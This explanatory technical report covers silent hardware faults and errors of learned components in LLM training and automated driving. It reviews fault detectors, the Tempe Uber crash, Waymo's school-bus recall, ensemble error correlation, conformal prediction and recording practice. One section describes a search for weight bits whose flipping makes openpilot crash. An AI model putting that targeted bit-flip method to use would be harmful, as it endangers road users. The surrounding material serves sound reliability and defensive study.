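### How well the detectors did

The simplest detector checks the loss for NaN or infinity and skips the step if it finds either. Tyagi and colleagues found that this allowed recovery in many cases that would otherwise have crashed, but it cannot detect a wrong but finite number.

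The detector of Altenbernd and colleagues measures the size of the weight update and raises an alarm when it jumps from one step to the next. The alarm threshold is lower when the gradient has also grown. It is 20 times the usual jump if the gradient's size rises by 1, and twice the usual jump if it rises by 100. After an alarm, the program repeats the step. Over 10,000 steps, faults raised the loss of the smallest model from 3.50 to 3.61, which set training back by 3,000 to 4,000 steps. With the detector, the loss was again 3.50, and running time increased by about 1 per cent. The fault-injection tool did not inject the fault again during the repeated step, so the result applies only when the second attempt is correct.

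*TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines which parts of a language model need protection. A model's attention layers calculate a "query" and a "key" for each word and compare them to determine which earlier words are relevant. Errors in queries and keys barely moved the loss at first but left the largest deviation at the end of training. Errors in most other parts of the forward pass caused bigger spikes that faded. A monitor that checks only for spikes would miss the more lasting damage.

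TrainSDC calculates all queries and keys twice and compares the results. For the rest of the forward pass, it measures how much the activations grow from layer to layer on each of six GPUs and compares each GPU with the median of the others. In the backward pass, it reduces the harm from bit flips rather than detecting them, by multiplying the gradients by 2¹⁵ and dividing them by the same number before the update. A gradient of 2⁻²⁰ has the exponent code 107, in which the bit worth 16 is 0, so flipping that bit would multiply the gradient by 65,536. After scaling, the code is 122 and the same bit is 1, so a flip makes the gradient smaller, which is much less harmful. The top exponent bit is still 0 after scaling, so the method cannot protect against a flip there.

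Xia and colleagues tested this on two models by flipping four random bits in each of 10, 1,000 or 100,000 activations. The table shows the share of 403 forward-pass faults that set off an alarm in each run.

| Model | 10 values corrupted | 1,000 values | 100,000 values | False alarms in clean steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-1B | 43.4% | 83.9% | 86.4% | 1 of 814 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 40.9% | 69.2% | 78.4% | 0 of 814 |

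The detector raises false alarms on about 0.06 per cent of steps. It missed 797 of the 2,418 forward faults in all runs, none of them in the queries or keys. The largest groups of missed faults were 135 in the attention weights, which determine how much each earlier word counts, and 96 in the scores from which the model calculates those weights. The number of misses in these two groups was the same whether 10 or 100,000 values were wrong. The model computes both the scores and the weights after the queries and keys have passed their check and before the next measurement of growth. By contrast, all 81 missed faults in the layers that normalise activations came from runs with only 10 wrong values.

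With a recall of only about 40 per cent, the protected Llama model still finished with the same perplexity as a clean one after 10 wrong values, while the unprotected model's perplexity was 4.0 higher. Most of that gain came from scaling the gradients, which alone reduced the increase to 0.07. At 100,000 wrong values, the unprotected models diverged, while the protected ones finished with perplexity only about 0.17 higher than clean ones. In the same test, a detector modelled on that of Altenbernd and colleagues left the Llama model's perplexity 2.5 higher at 10 wrong values, although the original detector had removed nearly all the damage in its designers' own experiment. The two experiments injected different faults, and the random flips that Xia and colleagues used resemble neither the blocks of zeros nor the regular patterns of the simulated GPU.

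### A network that drives

A car normally runs a network that is already trained, so an error cannot spread into later training steps, but a corrupted weight can distort one prediction after another. In *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this with openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system whose network estimates the lane, the car ahead and the path to follow. They connected openpilot to a driving simulator and flipped two bits in the network's weights during one-minute drives in four traffic situations.

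The researchers ranked the weights by their influence on the predicted path and kept the top 100. They then tried flipping individual bits in those weights, kept the flip that pushed the path furthest forward or sideways, and repeated the search for a second bit. Nearly all the chosen bits were exponent or sign bits. The simulator applied the flips at a dangerous moment, for example when the car was already close to the one ahead.

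| Bits flipped | Too close to car ahead | Left the lane | Forward collision | Side collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Two at random | 0.5% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Two at random among the 20 most influential weights | 1.5% | 1% | 1.5% | 0% |
| Two chosen by the search | 42.25% | 76% | 24.5% | 61% |

With the chosen bits, 85.5 per cent of the drives ended in a collision, on average about five seconds after the flip. When the researchers flipped the same kind of bits at a random moment, 80.5 per cent of the drives ended in a collision, so the choice of bits mattered far more than the timing. A newer version of openpilot with 16-bit weights was also vulnerable, with forward collisions in 27.5 per cent of the drives in two of the situations.

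The contrast with random flips is less clear than it looks in the table, because Zhao and colleagues flipped only sign bits in the random tests. A particle can strike any bit, and in a 32-bit weight, one flip in 32 on average hits the top exponent bit. The random rows therefore probably understate the danger of an accidental flip, and the last row describes a worst case or a deliberate attack. Neither set of results gives the probability that a particle causes a crash.

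Error-correcting memory would also change the result. Zhao and colleagues chose double flips because this kind of memory cannot correct two flips in one word. It does report them, though, so the fault would not be silent if the system reacted to the report. If the two flips are in different words, the memory corrects both. The experiment applies most directly to cars without error-correcting memory, and to errors that enter a weight after it leaves memory.

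### Limits, checksums and recomputation

The defence that adds the least overhead to a finished network is a limit on its activations. The designer runs the network on many normal examples and notes the largest activation in each layer, say 6. In service, the program replaces anything larger with 6, so an activation of 10³⁸ cannot outweigh the rest. Zhao and colleagues cite a 2021 version called range restriction. Like the assertions in the Chalmers engine program, the limit turns a large error into a small one but misses wrong values within the limit, such as the zeros that made up half of the wrong values in the GPU simulation.

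A checksum on a matrix product can detect smaller errors. Most of a network's work consists of multiplying a table of numbers A by another table B. The sum of each row of the product AB must equal the result of multiplying A by the row sums of B. For example:

- A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8).
- The product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), with sums of 41 and 93.
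- The row sums of B are 11 and 15, and 1 × 11 + 2 × 15 = 41, while 3 × 11 + 4 × 15 = 93.

If a fault turns the 22 into 26, the first row adds up to 45 and no longer matches 41. Multiplying two n-by-n tables takes n³ multiplications, while the check takes only n². Like the simpler checksums for messages, the check misses errors that cancel out. It also misses a weight that was already wrong in memory.

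Rounding makes the check harder in practice. BF16 numbers between 512 and 1,024 can only be multiples of 4, so the processor stores 1,001 as 1,000, and over a long row these differences can hide a real error. Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, solved this by adding up the results inside the GPU, where they still have 32 bits. Their system, AEGIS, treats a mismatch as a possible error, saves the inputs and repeats the calculation when the GPU would otherwise be idle. Many training programs also discard activations to save memory and calculate them again later. AEGIS condenses both results into short fingerprints and compares them bit for bit.

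AEGIS found 18 incidents and 13 faulty GPUs over 35 million GPU-hours of real training at ByteDance, which is about one incident every eight days for a job with 10,000 GPUs. It slowed training by 0.86 per cent. Most incidents had set off no alarm for NaN or infinity. Lei and colleagues know of only one other incident that AEGIS missed, but the other methods that could have revealed more are incomplete. This is better evidence than the injection experiments because the defects were real and nobody had chosen them to suit the detector.

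Checksums on matrix products would not be enough alone. Of the 23 defective GPUs that Zheng and colleagues examined, only four first showed an error in an ordinary matrix product. The others first failed in attention, normalisation and other operations, for which a simple checksum often does not exist. Recomputation can check any operation, but repeating it on the same GPU helps only if the defect does not produce the same wrong result again. When Zheng and colleagues repeated the suspect computations, some defective GPUs were wrong every time and others about once in 100 million attempts.

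They therefore also ran the same work on healthy GPUs. The order in which a program adds numbers affects the rounding, but if that order is fixed, two healthy GPUs must produce identical bits, so any difference proves a hardware fault. Fixing the order changed the time per step by less than 0.01 per cent. A car could get the second result from a lockstep core.

The defective GPUs at ByteDance had memory-error counts, temperatures and clock speeds like those of healthy ones, and only their results showed a pattern. The loss spiked in at least six of ten training runs started from the same saved state. The spikes in the later runs came at quite different steps from those in the first two, whereas a programming mistake would normally have caused spikes at the same step. Some GPUs failed only for inputs within a certain range. Every calculation has a correct result, which is the one the same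 network produces from the same input on a sound processor, so engineers can collect deviations from it and trace them to a device. If the network itself has learned something wrong, the sound processor gives the same wrong answer and the comparison shows no difference.

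## Errors of learned components that no fault explains

A neural network can receive a clear camera image, run on a working processor with every weight intact, and still label a pedestrian as a car. Calling its training faulty would not help a mechanic, because nobody can point to the weight or line of code that needs correcting.

### Why such errors have no signature

Engineers recognise many faults by a fault signature, a known pattern of symptoms that identifies a particular fault. For example, a pedal voltage near 0 V means a broken wire. If the loss spikes at different steps each time engineers repeat a training run, they suspect a defective GPU.

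The argument that a learned component's errors have no signature rests on four premises: no part is broken, repeating a calculation gives the same answer, no full specification defines the correct answer, and retraining moves the errors to other inputs. All four are largely true, but each has exceptions that designers can use.

Some errors come from a network's training, with no part broken, but many wrong detections come from faults that occur before the data reaches the network. If a knock tilts a camera by one degree, an object 50 metres away appears almost 0.9 metres from its real position, even though the network processes the misaligned picture correctly. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a study of cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light), describes calibration faults of this kind, in which each sensor still appears to work, and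 software faults such as frozen frames. These faults leave detectable signs, so engineers should rule them out before they blame the network. A frozen frame is identical to the one before it, and a tilted camera's measurements differ from the lidar's by the same angle in every direction.

Repeating the calculation on the same image doesn't reveal the error, but a moving car's camera rarely delivers the same image twice. A slight change in light or distance can make the network switch an ambiguous object from one class to another. This switching is a symptom of error, but it doesn't appear when the network is consistently wrong.

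The specification is missing because nobody can write down which patterns of pixels show a pedestrian. A test set supplies the right answers for only a limited number of images. Partial specifications do exist, such as the rules that solid objects do not vanish and that a driver in Texas must remain stopped for a school bus showing its stop signals. Such rules can prove some outputs wrong, though they cannot supply the right output for every image.

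Retraining matters because a fault's signature is useful only while the fault keeps its form. A broken wire produces the same voltage in every car of a model for years, but a new version of a network may fail on images that the old one handled correctly. Some errors still persist after retraining because the input is hard for any network, such as low sun or an object that rarely appears in the training data. In May 2026 Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, filed a recall because its cars might slow but not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Anyone can recognise this condition, and a company can collect examples of flooded lanes or keep its cars away from them.

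A recognisable condition is still much weaker evidence of an error than a signature. Suppose a network is normally wrong on one image in 10,000, but on one in 100 in glare. Glare makes an error a hundred times more likely, which is a good reason to slow down. But the network is still right on 99 of every 100 images with glare, so the glare does not show which output is wrong, as the broken wire's voltage does.

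### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The vehicle was driving itself, with an operator in the driver's seat. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs how the software classified her.

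| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle, from radar | None, and not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Other, from lidar | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between standing still and the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the left |
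| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The system tracked her until the crash but never classified her as a pedestrian. The wrong labels did harm mainly by disrupting the prediction of her path. The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and a goal typical of its class, such as following the lane for a vehicle. Her class changed repeatedly, and each time the software discarded her earlier positions. With only one position left, it could not calculate her speed, so it treated her as stationary or assumed that she would follow the lane, although she was crossing the road the whole time.

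Software that follows such a rule is working as designed, as Flight 72's flight computers were. The system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip.

A prediction based on her movement could have prevented the crash if the system had not discarded her earlier positions and the sensors had measured them accurately enough. Based on the speeds in the log, the car was about 47 metres from the point of impact with 2.5 seconds left, travelling at 20 metres per second. Uber had limited automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared and the rate at which braking could build up to 5 metres per second cubed, so the car needed about 42 metres to stop. With 1.2 seconds left, it had only about 22 metres, which was too short to stop.

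At that point the software detected an emergency and, as designed, suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added the delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The software then gave a warning and began to slow the car gently, because its designers had reserved hard braking for collisions that it could still avoid. The operator was expected to intervene, but she had been looking down towards her phone. The NTSB gave her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and Uber's poor assessment of safety risks as one contributing factor. Uber later changed the software so that it keeps an object's history when the object's classification changes, and brakes hard even if that can only make a collision less severe.

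### Who noticed the school-bus violations

In the autumn of 2025, some of Waymo's driverless cars stopped or slowed for a school bus and then drove on while its red lights were still flashing. Waymo explained this behavior in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The software had long contained a feature that kept cars from getting in the way of buses and other priority vehicles. A release of 20 August, which Waymo deployed widely in mid-September, changed how the software predicts other road users' intentions. After that, a waiting car sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and moved off. The filing does not state whether the new method uses a neural network, though prediction software of this kind usually does. The form has fields for the cause and for any warning that can occur, and Waymo left both empty.

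Waymo dates the first known event to 22 September and says it found it through field monitoring, the company's own review of its cars on the road. On the same day, a Waymo car drove around a stopped school bus in Atlanta while children were getting off. A media report about that incident led NHTSA to open an investigation on 17 October, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). NHTSA considered earlier cases very likely because the cars were covering about two million miles a week. The two accounts may describe the same event, but they differ on whether the car slowed to 5 mph or stopped first.

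Most of the known cases came from cameras unconnected with Waymo. School Transportation News reported that the school district in Austin, Texas, had put cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024 to catch drivers who pass them illegally. The district checked its recordings only after the Atlanta incident, and its bus drivers had reported nothing until then, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. The district's lawyers wrote in Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025) that by 20 November it had found 19 violations since the start of the school year, an average of 1.5 a week.

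Waymo's engineers had already identified the behaviour themselves in October, while analysing a rise in such events. The company's monitoring therefore worked, though it took several weeks. The bus cameras were a good check because they used none of the car's sensors or software, and because a traffic law defined exactly what the car should have done. In a town without such cameras, the count might have stayed at zero.

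Waymo updated its cars between 5 and 17 November and filed the recall, which covered 3,067 vehicles, in December. Five of Austin's 19 violations came after Waymo assured the district, in a letter of 5 November, that updates were in place. Some of those five may have involved cars still waiting for the update, but that cannot explain the violations of the following months. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that the district had documented 23 violations by late January. On 9 November 2026 the regulator announced a review of the remedy, covering 2,895 vehicles, because most of the incidents had happened after Waymo declared it complete (*US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, Claims Journal, 2026). Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March 2026 (*US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school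 bus safety violations*, The Straits Times).

The dates suggest that there was more than one error. Austin's recordings begin in the first week of classes in August, and Blad's count for Atlanta starts in May, but the release that Waymo blames did not reach most cars until mid-September. Lung and Carlson (2026) report in *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* that the company and the district discussed collecting data on different patterns of bus lights in December, which suggests difficulties in recognising the signals.

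A case from 12 January 2026 had another cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, describes how a Waymo car stopped correctly and prompted a remote assistant to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five cars with human drivers passed the same bus. A school bus camera would record the same behaviour whether a car had misjudged whether it was in the way or had received a wrong answer from a person, so the symptom is not a signature of either cause.

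### Second opinions from other networks

Comparing two copies of the same network can reveal only hardware faults. Different networks can correct each other only as far as their errors differ. Knight and Leveson's student programs had the same limitation. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) cites later work by Bishop that traced shared failures to gaps and ambiguities in the specification. For networks, the training data and labels take the place of the specification, and companies often train different networks on much the same data.

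Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, propose two measures for several networks that look for objects in the same scene. Coverage is one minus the average share of objects that every network gets wrong. Certainty is one minus the average share that at least one network gets wrong. Whatever voting rule the designer chooses,

certainty ≤ reliability ≤ coverage,

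because no vote can recover an object that all the networks have missed, and no sensible vote rejects an answer on which all of them are correctly agreed.

Suppose each of two networks gets 5 objects in 100 wrong. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on only 0.25 objects in 100 on average, so coverage (the share of objects that at least one network gets right) is 99.75 per cent. If they share 4 of their 5 errors, coverage is 96 per cent, so the second network can add at most one percentage point to the 95 per cent that the first achieves alone. Even that gain would require a voter that always picks the right network when only one is right.

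*Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) found that one cannot in general assume a low correlation between the errors of vision networks that process data from the same sensor. Much of the recent evidence comes from language models, whose answers are easier to compare. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured how strongly the errors of three language models correlated over 568 forecasts, where 0 means no relation and 1 means that the errors rise and fall together. The correlations for the three pairs were 0.82, 0.75 and 0.74, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. If the three models' errors are equally large, averaging their answers at such a correlation reduces the typical error by only 8 per cent, compared with 42 per cent if the errors were independent. These correlations probably overstate how much the models share misjudgements, because two forecasters who both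 rightly give an event a 70 per cent chance will have the same error whatever the outcome.

Multiple-choice questions avoid that difficulty because each has a settled answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3 per cent, and the best single model on 90.5 per cent. The vote did worse than the best model partly because the group included weaker models. The gap between 98.4 and 84.3 per cent shows that having a correct answer among the models' responses is of little use without a rule that can pick it out.

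A designer has to measure the errors that networks share on data from the actual task, and cannot infer them from the makers' names. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer, or with the same architecture or a similar size, agreed more often when both were wrong. More accurate models also had more strongly correlated errors, so replacing both networks with better ones may leave fewer errors but a larger proportion of them shared. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), by contrast, found no clear difference between models of the same family and others. Its small models had to make rough estimates of quantities. On one set of questions, combining 15 of them did not reduce their common bias, whereas independent biases would have shrunk by a factor of 3.87. The two papers may disagree because they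 used different tasks and model sizes.

### Consistency in place of plausibility

The range check on a pedal voltage has no direct equivalent for a network that names objects, since "bicycle" is always a possible answer. Engineers can still test whether successive outputs fit together. A person walking at 1.4 metres per second moves 14 centimetres between two frames taken a tenth of a second apart. If a detected pedestrian appears to move 3 metres in that time, which is 30 metres per second, at least one of the two detections must be wrong.

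In Tempe, the network changed its classification of the woman repeatedly within about four seconds. Real vehicles do not turn into bicycles, so a simple counter of class changes could have raised an alarm before the car was too close to stop. The alarm would have shown only that something about the object was doubtful, but that is enough for a cautious driver to slow down. The counter would not have detected the error if the network had steadily labelled her as a vehicle.

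Comparisons between sensors catch some steady errors, because radar and cameras respond to different properties of an object. A radar keeps measuring distances when low sun blinds a camera. But fog can weaken the camera and the lidar at once, and *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* warns that software that combines sensor data often assumes that disturbances affect each sensor independently. Delays can also cause errors in the combined data. If camera data arrive a tenth of a second late in a vehicle travelling at 20 metres per second, stationary objects ahead appear 2 metres too far away. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) similarly finds that, for weaknesses in performance, using different sensor principles can often reduce the common influences to a minimum but cannot eliminate them.

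None of these comparisons would have stopped the Waymo cars that drove off because they seemed to be blocking the bus. The sensors located the bus correctly and the cars' movements were physically possible, so the only error was the decision to drive off.

### Unfamiliar inputs and false alarms

An anomaly detector checks the network's input instead of its output. In a common design, engineers record the values that one of the network's inner layers produces for each training image and calculate their average and spread across the training images. In service, the detector measures how far the values for a new image lie from that average and raises an alarm if the distance exceeds a threshold. It can flag an overturned lorry or a flooded road even if nobody listed those cases in advance, provided that the layer's values for them differ from those for the training images.

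The detector measures how unfamiliar an input is, which is only loosely related to error. A new advertisement on a bus may trigger the detector without doing any harm. The detector raises no alarm when the network makes a confident error on a familiar kind of image, such as a stopped school bus in daylight for a network trained on American streets.

False alarms are the other difficulty, because errors are rare. Suppose a network is wrong on one frame in 10,000, and a detector flags 95 per cent of the wrong frames but also wrongly flags 1 per cent of the right ones. At 10 frames a second, the network processes 36,000 frames in an hour of driving.

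| | Frames per hour | Alarms per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Network wrong | 3.6 | 3.4 |
| Network right | 35,996.4 | 360 |

Only 3.4 of about 363 alarms, or 0.94 per cent, are real, and a car that braked hard for every alarm would be unusable. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 10,500 frames. Checking only the 1 per cent of frames in which something is close ahead would reduce false alarms to 3.6 an hour, but the proportion of alarms that are real would stay the same unless errors are more common in those frames.

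A designer can also make the system wait until an alarm has lasted several frames before acting on it. This removes alarms caused by random noise but not those caused by a shadow, which may last as long as a real hazard. The vehicle also travels further before it responds. During Uber's one-second delay, the car in Tempe covered nearly 19 metres.

Designers need to choose the response to an alarm as carefully as the threshold. During a power failure in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars could not handle the loss of the traffic lights and stopped, according to Lung and Carlson. Stopping was a cautious response, but it blocked other traffic because the same unfamiliar condition affected many cars at once. In January, the car in Austin requested help because of uncertainty about the bus, but the help it received was wrong.

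### A threshold with a guarantee

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that replaces the single answer of a network with a set of answers, chosen so that the set contains the right one at a stated rate. It needs n labelled images that played no part in the training. For each of them, the engineer calculates a score,

s = 1 − p,

where p is the probability that the network gave to the correct class. A high score therefore means a bad answer. If α is the permitted share of misses, the threshold q is the score at position

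k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

when the scores are in rising order, with the brackets meaning that one rounds up. In service, the set contains every class to which the network gives a probability of at least 1 − q.

With 999 images and α = 0.05, k is 950. Suppose the 950th score is 0.80. The set for a new object then includes every class to which the network gives a probability of at least 0.20. If the network gives 0.50 to vehicle, 0.30 to bicycle, 0.15 to pedestrian and 0.05 to other, the set is {vehicle, bicycle}, and the car has to allow for the movements of both. A poor network produces larger sets, so the size of the sets also shows when the answers are too vague to use.

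The guarantee is

P(the set contains the correct class) ≥ 1 − α.

If the new image comes from the same source as the 999 others, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places among them, so it has a 95 per cent chance of taking one of places 1 to 950. This holds for any network, which is why the method suits a component that nobody can fully specify.

The guarantee holds only if the images the car meets in use are similar to the 999 used to set the threshold. Suppose the car spends a tenth of its time in conditions that those images did not include, such as snow. The guarantee still holds for the other nine-tenths, so the overall rate could fall to 0.9 × 95 = 85.5 per cent, and an engineer who looks only at the threshold would not notice. Frames from one drive are also so alike that a thousand of them contain much less information than a thousand images from different streets.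 Each retraining changes the scores, so the engineer has to calculate a new threshold.

Even with similar data, the 95 per cent is an average over all images. If one object in 1,000 is a person pushing a bicycle, the set could miss every such person and the guarantee would still hold. The guarantee allows the set in the example above to leave out "pedestrian", as long as such misses are rare enough overall. Engineers can calculate a separate threshold for each class, but a guarantee of 95 per cent requires at least 19 examples from the class, and one of 99.99 per cent requires at least 9,999. Collecting that many is difficult for objects that are dangerous because they are rare.

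A guarantee that 95 per cent of prediction sets contain the true class is weak for a car. At 10 frames a second, it permits 1,800 misses an hour for a single object in view. A stricter guarantee produces larger sets, and once most sets contain every class, they are no longer useful for choosing the car's next action.

### Rules that limit the command

An envelope monitor leaves the network's answer alone and checks whether the resulting command stays within simple safety limits. It is the monitor–actuator pair with a learned component in the place of the main unit. For a stationary obstacle, the smallest safe distance is

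d = vρ + v²/(2b),

where v is the car's speed, ρ the delay before it brakes and b its braking. With 20 metres per second, half a second and 7 metres per second squared, d is 10 + 28.6, or about 39 metres. If anything lies in the car's path at a shorter distance, the monitor brakes. Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, published a fuller set of such formulas in 2017 under the name Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, with terms for moving cars and for the distance to each side.

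The rule does not depend on what the obstacle is, so the misclassifications in Tempe would not have affected it, but it would still have acted late. The lidar first placed the woman partly in the car's lane 1.5 seconds before impact, at about 27 metres. Braking at the full rate half a second later would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to roughly 26 mph. To stop in time, the monitor would have needed to use her movement towards the lane, which it could only have calculated from the positions that the main software had discarded.

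A monitor that takes its list of objects from the network also misses whatever the network misses. A monitor can avoid some of this dependence by using the raw lidar measurements and treating any solid group of points above the road as an obstacle, though it will then occasionally brake for a cloud of exhaust. The car in Tempe already had an independent monitor, Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking, but Uber had switched it off while its own system was driving. The NTSB found that this had removed a layer of redundancy without fully replacing it.

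Waymo's remedy is also a rule of this kind. The company told NHTSA that the updated software no longer prioritises getting out of a vehicle's way over remaining stopped for a bus with flashing lights. Engineers can verify such a rule much more easily than a prediction network. But the car can apply it only if it has recognised the bus and its signals, which is again a task for a network. The car that had to query a person in Michigan about the signals had stopped correctly but lacked the information that the rule depends on.

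### What the standards ask for

The coverage figures in ISO 26262 depend on a list of faults, and no such list exists for a trained network's own errors. For these errors, carmakers use a separate standard, ISO 21448 (2022), which deals with hazards that arise even though nothing has failed. These hazards may come from design limits, such as a sensor's short range or a network's inaccuracy, or from misuse that the maker could have foreseen.

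The standard requires carmakers to look for triggering conditions, which are circumstances such as glare that turn a limitation into a hazard. It classifies situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the carmaker knows about them. The carmaker must make known hazardous situations rarer or safer, test for unknown ones, argue that the remaining risk is acceptable, and keep monitoring cars in service. In September 2025, field monitoring revealed a previously unknown hazardous situation in which the software mistook a school bus for a blocked priority vehicle.

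Testers can use a method by Alan Turing and I. J. Good to estimate roughly how likely the next error is to come from a condition they have not yet recorded. If they have sorted N errors by condition, and n₁ conditions have occurred exactly once, the probability is about n₁/N. With 200 errors and 30 conditions seen once, that is 15 per cent. The estimate depends on how finely the testers divide the conditions, and it holds only for the roads on which they collected the errors. It is still more informative than a coverage figure that leaves out unlisted conditions.

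ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies these ideas to artificial intelligence in road vehicles. (A publicly available specification, or PAS, can be published faster than a full ISO standard.) It calls for safety requirements on the training and test data as well as on the network, and for a written argument that connects each requirement to evidence. It also covers protective measures around the network and monitoring its performance after release. It sets no single numerical target for the network, so two competent assessors could disagree about the same argument.

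Aviation guidance is similar. In the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, published in 2024, the European regulator asks applicants to define the conditions in which a network will operate, show that the data represent those conditions, and demonstrate that the network's performance holds on unseen data. The aircraft should then detect when it leaves those conditions. The regulator calls the whole process learning assurance. It published a first proposal for formal specifications on trustworthy AI in November 2025, and the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE have been drafting a joint development standard.

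All of this evidence concerns one version of the software. Waymo has said its cars encounter school buses thousands of times a week, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. Suppose a new release makes an error in one encounter in 1,000. A test with 500 encounters would have a 61 per cent chance of showing no errors, while the fleet would make several within a week. An engineer can trace those errors to the release only if the cars have logged the network's inputs and which version was running.

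## What to record so that a silent fault can be found

After a sudden surge, an investigator may have to decide between a driver who pressed the accelerator and a computer that misread it. A stored value helps only if the two explanations would leave different values. Statisticians measure this with a likelihood ratio,

LR = P(record | fault) / P(record | no fault),

the factor by which a record changes the odds of a fault. If the recorder stores the pedal position that the software accepted, 71 per cent is as likely after a misreading as after a real press. The ratio is 1, and the odds stay where they were.

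Suppose one surge in 1,000 has an electronic cause. A camera aimed at the pedals shows a free accelerator in 95 per cent of those cases, and in 1 per cent of the others somebody misreads the footage and reports a free pedal. Such a report is therefore 95 times as likely when the cause is electronic, and it raises the probability of an electronic cause from 0.1 to about 9 per cent. If the uncorrected sensor voltage also indicates a free pedal, with the same ratio and with errors independent of the camera's, the probability rises to about 90 per cent. Designers can therefore list the rival explanations and add values to the record until no two explanations would leave the same traces.

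### Raw values and a second witness

For a pedal, the raw values are the converter counts of both sensors and of any calibration reading, before the software corrects them. If these were recorded, the error Belt proposed would appear as a low calibration count. Toyota moved away from recording raw values. NHTSA's *Supplemental Report, DP14-003, EDR Examples* shows that the 2010 Corolla stored a pedal voltage in steps of 0.039 V, while the 2013 model stored a percentage of full throttle. The older record resolved pedal travel to about 1.3 per cent, but it contained only one voltage, so an investigator could not repeat the comparison between the two sensors.

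Raw values don't reveal a wiring fault that raises the voltages themselves. Finding one requires evidence that doesn't depend on that wiring, and accounts from people in the car are often unreliable. In one case in the same NHTSA report, a passenger in a 2013 Corolla said he had seen his wife's foot on the brake as the car surged into a house. The recorder showed the brake off throughout. It showed the accelerator at zero 1.75 seconds before the impact, at 79 per cent half a second later and then at 100 per cent. NHTSA's staff checked the view from the passenger seat and found it difficult to tell which pedal a foot was on.

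A pedal camera could settle such a dispute. It needs infrared light for night driving, a few seconds of backup power and a connection to the recorder that bypasses the pedal electronics. Ten images a second would show where the driver's foot was and roughly how far down it held the pedal, but not how hard it pressed.

A switch at the accelerator's rest position, with its own wire to the recorder, would be cheaper. It would show whether the pedal was pressed, but not how hard. A stuck switch is a latent fault, so the software should compare the switch with the pedal sensors on every trip. The 2010 Corolla has something similar for the brake pedal, whose signal travels on a different path from the speed, engine speed and accelerator values.

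### Flags, small disagreements and versions

Each stored value needs its validity flag. If the system used a substitute value, the record should contain both the received value and the substitute. On Flight 72, for example, the flight computers used a remembered angle of attack for 1.2 seconds while the sensor unit was sending different values.

Empty memory also needs a flag. According to NHTSA's *Background information regarding Toyota EDRs* (2011), blank pages in these recorders contain default values, some of them nonzero. Certain units from the supplier TRW default to 6,000 revolutions per minute and 78.3 mph, which a reader could mistake for data from a fast-moving car.

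Recording disagreements too small to raise an alarm can give years of warning. The ratio check in the earlier pedal example allows a gap of 0.35 V between the sensors. If one sensor drifts by 0.01 V a month, the check raises no alarm for almost three years, but a record of each month's largest gap would show the drift long before that. The software could also count the gaps in each of eight size ranges, which takes 32 bytes with four-byte counters. A record of gaps would still miss an error that raises both signals in proportion.

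The recorder should also identify the software and calibration data in use. A fingerprint, a short number calculated from the whole program, is safer than a version number because it also changes when somebody installs the wrong file or a stored instruction changes. Investigators need the version in each record to check whether unexplained events are concentrated in one version. Suppose a new version accounts for a tenth of all driving but six of eight unexplained events. If the version made no difference, the chance of it accounting for six or more would be about one in 43,000.

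### One clock for all signals

Another 2010 Corolla in NHTSA's report crashed into metal trash bins while parking. The driver said he had braked. The table gives the end of the record.

| Time before the trigger | Speed | Engine speed | Accelerator | Brake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 5.0 mph | 800 rpm | 0.78 V, released | Off |
| 1 s | 8.7 mph | 2,000 rpm | 0.78 V, released | Off |
| 0 s | 17.4 mph | 2,800 rpm | 3.79 V, fully pressed | Off |

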